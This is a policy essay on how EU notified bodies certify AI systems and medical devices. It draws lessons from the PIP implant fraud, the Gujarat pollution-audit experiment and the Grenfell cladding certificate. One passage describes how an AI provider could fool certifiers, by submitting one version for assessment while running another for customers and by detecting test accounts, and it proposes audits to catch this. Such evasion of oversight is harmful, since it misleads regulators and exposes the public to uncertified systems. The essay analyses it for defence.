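Legislators responded with Regulation 2023/607, which let manufacturers keep selling existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by that September. The device also had to remain safe and could not change significantly in design or purpose. If the current deadlines hold, the transition will end almost twelve years after the original regulation was adopted.

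Besides the notified bodies, the Commission blamed unprepared manufacturers and the much stricter requirements for existing devices. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted factory audits and clinical studies. But each extension weakened the reform, because devices stayed on sale with certificates issued under the old system, which had failed to stop PIP. The extensions also gave more time to competitors of manufacturers who had prepared early.

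### The Commission's plan to simplify the rules

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the regulation. The proposal would set time limits for conformity assessments, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). It would also end the fixed five-year life of certificates, according to *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) describes a separate Commission draft, published four days earlier, that sets out uniform procedures for notified bodies.

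Member states broadly welcomed the plan but had doubts about some details. *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report from the Council of the European Union, records that several worried about the cost of involving joint assessment teams in the routine monitoring of notified bodies. Several governments also feared that the plan's cut to the fees small manufacturers pay could make some notified bodies financially unsustainable. Others were cautious about the combined effect of the many simplifications, which include more flexible and less frequent audits. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, warned that simplification must not increase the differences between notified bodies in different countries.

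According to Medical Device Network, the proposal would also take medical devices that use AI out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Their AI requirements would then come through the medical device rules, much as the Digital Omnibus arranged for machinery. Several member states supported this, but some wanted the Commission to have more power to set AI requirements for devices. A certifier now deciding whether to seek AI designation for medical software could spend money on an approval it will never need.

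The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee approved amendments that largely keep it, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their negotiating position on 8 December 2026, according to the TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. Parliament and the member states must still agree on a common text.

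The TÜV-Verband, whose members sell independent checks, warned that the member states' version would mean fewer such checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. It suggested reducing audits and costs only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. This seems sensible only if the record includes tests of the products themselves, since PIP also had a record of renewed certificates.

### Would the same fraud work with AI?

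An AI provider could deceive a notified body much as PIP did. It could submit one version of its software for assessment and run a cheaper one for customers, or describe training data that it never used. If the documents were consistent, reviewing them would not detect either deception.

The lesson from the missing gel is that auditors should compare records that the provider had no reason to falsify in a coordinated way. If the maker of the ticket-counter software states that three people labelled each of its 10,000 test images, the labelling firm should have charged for 30,000 labels. An auditor who finds invoices for only 10,000 has reason to investigate, and needs no knowledge of machine learning to notice the discrepancy.

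Unannounced checks could be cheaper for AI than for implants. The notified body could use the live system as an ordinary customer would, then compare its answers with those of the version it certified. A face-analysis program should usually give the same label to the same image, but for a system whose answers vary, the body would have to compare many answers statistically. A provider that recognised the test account could route its queries to the certified version, so the body would need accounts that look like any other customer's.

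The AI Act allows a notified body to do much of this but does not require it to. Schmitt shows the danger of leaving that choice to the body. A body could put unannounced checks into its contracts with providers, but it might lose customers to its competitors if it were the only one to do so.

### Can providers shop for a lenient body?

Medical device manufacturers could choose among notified bodies in many countries, and the bodies competed for their business. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant that resembled one known to have injured patients, and found a body willing to certify it. This was a single investigation, but it showed that a manufacturer with a bad product might need to persuade only the most lenient certifier in Europe.

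AI providers will have the same freedom to choose a notified body. The AI Act requires a notified body to tell the others when it refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate, so a provider cannot easily hide a formal refusal. It could more easily hide an application that it withdrew because it expected to fail. The Medical Devices Regulation requires both the manufacturer and the notified body to disclose such withdrawals. The AI Act has no equally explicit rule, although the provider's declaration that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere might cover them.

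A shortage of bodies reduces this kind of shopping, because a provider that waits a year for any body cannot be selective. Competition is likely to become a greater problem once more bodies are available, particularly if harmonised standards then let many biometric providers avoid notified bodies, which would make each remaining customer worth more to a body.

### Will AI have the same queue?

Team-NB has warned that medical device bodies may not get their AI designations in time, and the earlier queue gives some support to this. If the first AI designation for biometrics also took 14 months from the opening of applications, a country that began accepting applications today would not have a designated body when the rules start in December 2027.

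The AI procedure should be faster, since it involves no joint assessment and gives other countries only two weeks to object to an accredited applicant. Existing product bodies can also start under the interim power. Legislators have reduced the risk of a queue partly by leaving out joint assessment, the EU's main safeguard against weak national approval. They could restore some of it by having experts from other countries join the national authority when it reviews its first AI bodies, a year or two after designating them.

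A queue would also do less harm in most of the cases where the AI Act requires a notified body than it does for medical devices. Hospitals may have no substitute if a manufacturer withdraws a heart device for children, but a stadium can check tickets without identifying faces. Delays to emotion recognition at ticket counters would cost the provider money but leave few members of the public worse off. AI that detects tumours is the important exception, because long delays to good products would harm patients.

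### Updates and old certificates

When TÜV Rheinland issued PIP a five-year design certificate in March 2004, the product already differed from the file. An AI certificate can go out of date without any fraud. A provider that updates a biometric system every month would release 48 versions during the four years the system's certificate is valid.

Fully assessing each version would be impractical, so regulators want to approve some changes in advance. Under the Commission's medical device proposal, the manufacturer and the notified body would agree on a plan of permitted changes, which the manufacturer could then make without fresh approval. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* links these plans to adaptive technologies such as AI. The AI Act already has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified at the first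 assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Such a plan needs specific limits to be useful. For the ticket-counter software, it might allow retraining on new images if accuracy stays above a fixed level for every age group on a test set that the notified body holds. A plan that merely allowed "performance improvements" would let the provider decide what it could change.

### Where the comparison fails

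Software is easier to inspect than implants in one respect. Copies of the same software version are identical, so a fault found in one is present in all of them, whereas the quality of the gel in implants may vary between batches. The provider can also withdraw a bad version within hours, while women with PIP implants needed surgery to have them removed. But a faulty update can reach every customer just as quickly, before a notified body knows about the update.

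The standard for judging the product is less clear for AI. PIP's file specified a particular gel, so the question was whether the implants contained it. No comparable fact settles whether a face-recognition system is "appropriately" accurate. An AI certifier could therefore judge a system poorly without missing anything a court would call an obvious anomaly, which would make it harder for an injured person to prove fault.

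Harm to people's rights is also harder to notice. A ruptured implant causes symptoms, and a surgeon can remove and examine it. Yet according to TÜV Rheinland, the reported rupture rate showed no sign of trouble for years. A supporter who is turned away from a stadium because a camera misidentified them sees only one mistake. Discovering that the cameras misidentify black supporters three times as often as white ones requires data on thousands of visitors. Complaints and incident reports are therefore less reliable for catching harm from AI, so checks before sale and regular tests afterwards matter more.

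The liability judgments may not carry over to AI either. In Schmitt, the Court of Justice relied on the medical device directive's aim of protecting patients. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, consider what the ruling means for certification more generally. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so the supporter at the gate could argue that the certifier's work was meant to protect him too. National courts would have to decide whether he can claim damages, and how much he should receive for being wrongly refused entry.

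## Does it matter who pays the evaluator and who supervises the accreditor?

The company under assessment usually chooses and pays its evaluator. An evaluator that reports too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. PIP, the implant maker, kept the same certifier from 1997 until inspectors discovered its fraud in 2010. Such a scandal cannot show how much harm the payment did, because auditors can also miss fraud through carelessness. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, provides better evidence.

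### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and smoke, and reports to the state's pollution control board.

The rules already contained safeguards. Audit team members needed relevant degrees, and the board recertified each team every two years. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

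In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the board and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to the new arrangement, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the 233 factories and paid the auditors from a central pool. The flat fee of about $900 covered the work and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy, which they judged by comparing the auditors' readings with the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned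 about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

The colleges also repeated readings at some of the other factories, where the auditors did not expect to be checked. Auditors there had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to raise suspicion.

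Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings showed it. Under the new arrangement, the gap was about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned them to. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

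The factories also polluted less under the new arrangement, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it falls by nearly half when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

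### Which change mattered?

The researchers simultaneously changed how auditors were assigned, how they were paid and how their work was checked, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of how other industries organise audits, cites the experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the audited firm does not pay them. The experiment does not support a claim that specific, because the auditors also knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

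The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, although the researchers had not randomised that step. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at factories that had hired them directly, which suggests that the prospect of a check improves accuracy by itself.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. Assigning auditors to factories would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

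In a companion paper, the same researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more, even in Gujarat's ordinary market. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could shrink if the people who repeat the readings start colluding with the auditors.

Studies of vehicle inspection suggest that it matters a great deal whether car owners can choose their inspector. Raji and colleagues report that owners who can choose prefer lenient inspectors and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that fails their car.

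### The certificate for Grenfell Tower's cladding

In Gujarat, the engineering colleges checked the auditors. An accreditor is supposed to check most certifiers, and the Grenfell Tower fire showed what can happen when it does so badly. The fire killed 72 people in a London block of flats in June 2017. It spread quickly mainly because of the cladding, which consisted of aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. Arconic made the panels in France. In *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), the Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined how such products reached the market.

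The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, had issued a certificate for the panels in January 2008. Arconic had given the BBA fire test certificates only for panels fixed with rivets, but the builders used panels folded into "cassettes" on the tower. The BBA's certificate did not state that the panels were unsuitable for buildings over 18 metres, and its front page showed a picture of a tall building. The BBA had let Arconic negotiate the wording. Between 2013 and 2015 Arconic failed to answer the BBA's requests for information, but the BBA kept the certificate in force.

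The BBA also learned in 2014 that its certificate for Kingspan's K15 insulation contained a very serious misstatement about fire performance. It did not report this to the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which had accredited it for this work.

### What the accreditor missed

UKAS is a non-profit organisation, but most of its income comes from fees from the bodies it accredits. Its policy was to examine each type of certification at least once every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it examined the BBA's certification of wall and cladding products only once, in 2009. UKAS also accredited BRE, a former government laboratory, to carry out large-scale fire tests on cladding. It should have watched a test at least every four years, but its records show that it watched only one between 2008 and 2016.

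When UKAS examined the BBA, it mainly checked whether the certifier had followed the steps in its contracts with manufacturers. The contract for Arconic's panels listed topics such as "behaviour under fire" without specifying what staff should do about them. An assessor could therefore confirm that the BBA had considered fire, but not that it had done so competently.

In July 2017, a month after the fire, UKAS sent assessors to look at this certificate. They required two corrections, both of which the BBA had already planned, and overlooked the missing test results for cassettes. The lead assessor had worked on certification at the BBA until 2012. Choosing him complied with UKAS's policy, which required a gap of only two years, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry called it unwise because he was assessing a period when he had worked there.

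In 2021 a UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on BRE's documentation and internal audits. BRE objected, so UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting him, then withdrew that version too. When the assessor returned that summer, he made many adverse findings, but by then the discussion had moved from BRE's past failings to its current performance.

The Inquiry concluded that UKAS "left a great deal to trust". It blamed this attitude and the missed assessments, but did not show that UKAS was lenient to protect its fees. Changing how UKAS was funded would not by itself have led it to send anyone to watch a fire test.

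UKAS was the UK's national accreditation body under the same 2008 EU regulation that now governs the accreditors of AI notified bodies. That regulation's safeguards, including non-profit status and peer evaluation, did not prevent these failures. As a simple check, an AI authority could ask its accreditor to publish, for each type of AI assessment, how many audits it planned to watch and how many it watched.

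### What the UK government has done since

The Inquiry recommended that a public regulator assess construction products and issue the certificates itself. According to the UK government's guidance page *National regulation*, ministers are acting on all 58 of the Inquiry's recommendations. But they accepted this one only "in principle", and manufacturers will keep using private certifiers.

The *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) from MHCLG, the housing ministry, instead plans to require every UK certifier and testing laboratory in the sector to hold a licence from the regulator. Licence holders will have to act in the public interest, manage conflicts of interest and report suspected breaches of the law. Accreditation will count as evidence for a licence but will not be enough to get one. If the regulator has specific concerns about a product, it will be able to insist on doing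 its own assessment before anyone sells the product.

The regulator will also supervise UKAS's work on construction products. It will review UKAS's performance periodically and set up an oversight board. UKAS will have to publish more about its findings, and MHCLG expects it to make more unannounced visits. When the Inquiry reported, UKAS said it had already changed its procedures, but MHCLG wants more evidence that the changes have worked.

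These were still plans in February 2026, and some need legislation. According to the UK government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* page, the consultation has closed and ministers have published a response.

There is some evidence that supervising evaluators improves their work. Raji and colleagues cite a study of financial auditors in which firms that the US oversight board could inspect produced better audits than firms it could not. The firms it could not inspect typically audited foreign companies, so other differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

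### Remedies for AI evaluation

The AI Act's independence rules bar a notified body from earning consultancy income from the providers it assesses, but they don't stop it from depending on those providers' assessment fees. Seven remedies could reduce that dependence or limit the damage it does.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Do the EU's AI rules contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned evaluators | Providers choose a lenient evaluator | Several qualified bodies must be available | Only in special cases |
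| Pooled fees | Evaluators fear losing a client | Someone must collect the money and set the fee | Not for notified bodies |
| Re-testing of a sample | Careless or invented results | Extra tests, and access for a second laboratory | Authorities may re-test, but need not re-test a sample |
| Public reports | Buyers cannot judge an evaluator's work | Removing trade secrets and personal data | The public sees some certificates, but not full reports |
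| Rotation | Evaluators grow too close to clients | New evaluators must learn the system | No |
| Liability | Evaluators do not bear the cost of their mistakes | Insurance and long court cases | Insurance is compulsory, but damages depend on national law |
| Protected access for researchers | Official tests miss a harm | Risks to security and privacy | Only in the voluntary code for general-purpose models |

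Assigning evaluators and pooling their fees would work best together. For the ticket-counter software, an authority could draw a name from the notified bodies with the right codes, and the provider would pay a standard fee into a fund, so it could not reward a favourable result. If the authority set the fee too low, evaluators would skimp on the work, as they did in Gujarat. If only one body held the right codes, assignment would make no difference, because the provider would already have no choice of evaluator.

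Under EU law, the Commission already selects the notified body for many systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, though the provider still pays that body.

Re-testing would probably deter the most misconduct for the money, although it works less well when an evaluator does few assessments. If an authority re-tests a random fifth of assessments, an evaluator that falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-tested (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For an evaluator that falsifies two, the chance is 36%. In a small AI market, the authority would therefore need to re-test a larger share.

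A difference between two AI test results is weaker evidence of misconduct than a difference between two pollution readings. In Gujarat, auditors and the colleges that rechecked their readings used the same equipment and standard procedures. Government AI institutes, however, got different scores for the same model because their software and settings differed. An AI authority should therefore have a second laboratory repeat the original test exactly before it links evaluators' fees to accuracy.

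Public reports would make it harder for companies to misuse audits. Raji and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sells hiring software, made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit. The face-recognition company Clearview AI cited a civil-liberties group's method when it advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups". Accuracy did not settle the legal questions about how it had collected the faces. A published report should therefore include the assessment's scope and limits as well as its result.

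The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before. But a new auditor has to learn how the company works, and research on financial audits found few benefits from changing the partner in charge. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could serve a factory, yet false reports were common. Rotation gives an auditor less reason to please a client it will soon lose, but the next auditor can still compete for the client by being lenient.

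Liability has the advantage that no authority needs to predict which checks an evaluator will skip. But courts may take more than a decade to decide who was at fault, as the PIP case showed.

### Researchers whom no company hired

Outside researchers can ask questions that neither the provider nor its evaluator thought to ask. The US standards agency NIST tested face-recognition products for years without measuring how errors differed between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues credit an independent audit called Gender Shades with prompting NIST to start measuring this. NIST then found that Asian and African American people could be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

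Such research can be legally risky. Researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist order over their study of Facebook's advertising, and Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch. Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society organisations that had scrutinised it. A large company can afford such a dispute much more easily than a university team or a small charity.

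A law could protect researchers who follow set rules on security and personal data, and require companies to give them access for testing. Raji and colleagues also propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help auditors decide where to look. Complaints alone would underrepresent some kinds of problem in poorer and minority neighbourhoods, where people are less likely to report them.

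The EU's Code of Practice protects some outside testing of general-purpose models, but only if the developer has signed the code. The AI Act gives outside researchers no similar right to test stadium cameras or a tool that ranks job applicants. Open access to the cameras could expose visitors' faces or help someone evade a ban. Instead, a regulator could approve researchers and have them work with test images on a secure system, but it should not let the provider veto their questions.

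### The case for letting clients pay

Having the provider pay the evaluator has advantages. A provider with an urgent update can hire a specialist within days, while a public authority may need to run a tender first. The provider also knows which skills its product requires, and its customers, rather than taxpayers, pay for the assessment.

Public bodies would struggle to replace private evaluators. MHCLG reports that the UK has no capacity to assess some construction products for which assessment is compulsory, and that regulators have to compete with private clients for laboratory time. A public AI evaluator would have to compete with AI developers for specialists.

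Government funding does not guarantee independence either, because a government department, like a manufacturer, may prefer not to pay for unwelcome findings. BRE used to advise the British government on building safety. After its privatisation, it worked under contracts with the ministry, which told it not to volunteer policy advice. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry also found that the ministry had cut short BRE's investigation of an earlier fire, at Lakanal House in London.

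Defenders of client payment also argue that reputation keeps evaluators honest, since a well-known evaluator has more to lose from a scandal than it can earn from one client. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can work better where a few large firms dominate the market, but add that recent American experience shows even those firms need oversight. An evaluator's reputation also suffers only if someone discovers its bad work. In Gujarat, the board gave most audit reports only a cursory review, so a factory gained little by paying for an honest one.

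These are good reasons to keep private evaluators and have providers pay for them, but weaker reasons to let a provider choose its own. California's SB 813 bars payments that depend on the result, but a company can still hire a different evaluator next time. The Commission could test a stronger safeguard on the systems for which it already selects the notified body. It could assign qualified bodies at random, have a second laboratory repeat some of their tests, and compare the results with those from bodies that providers chose.
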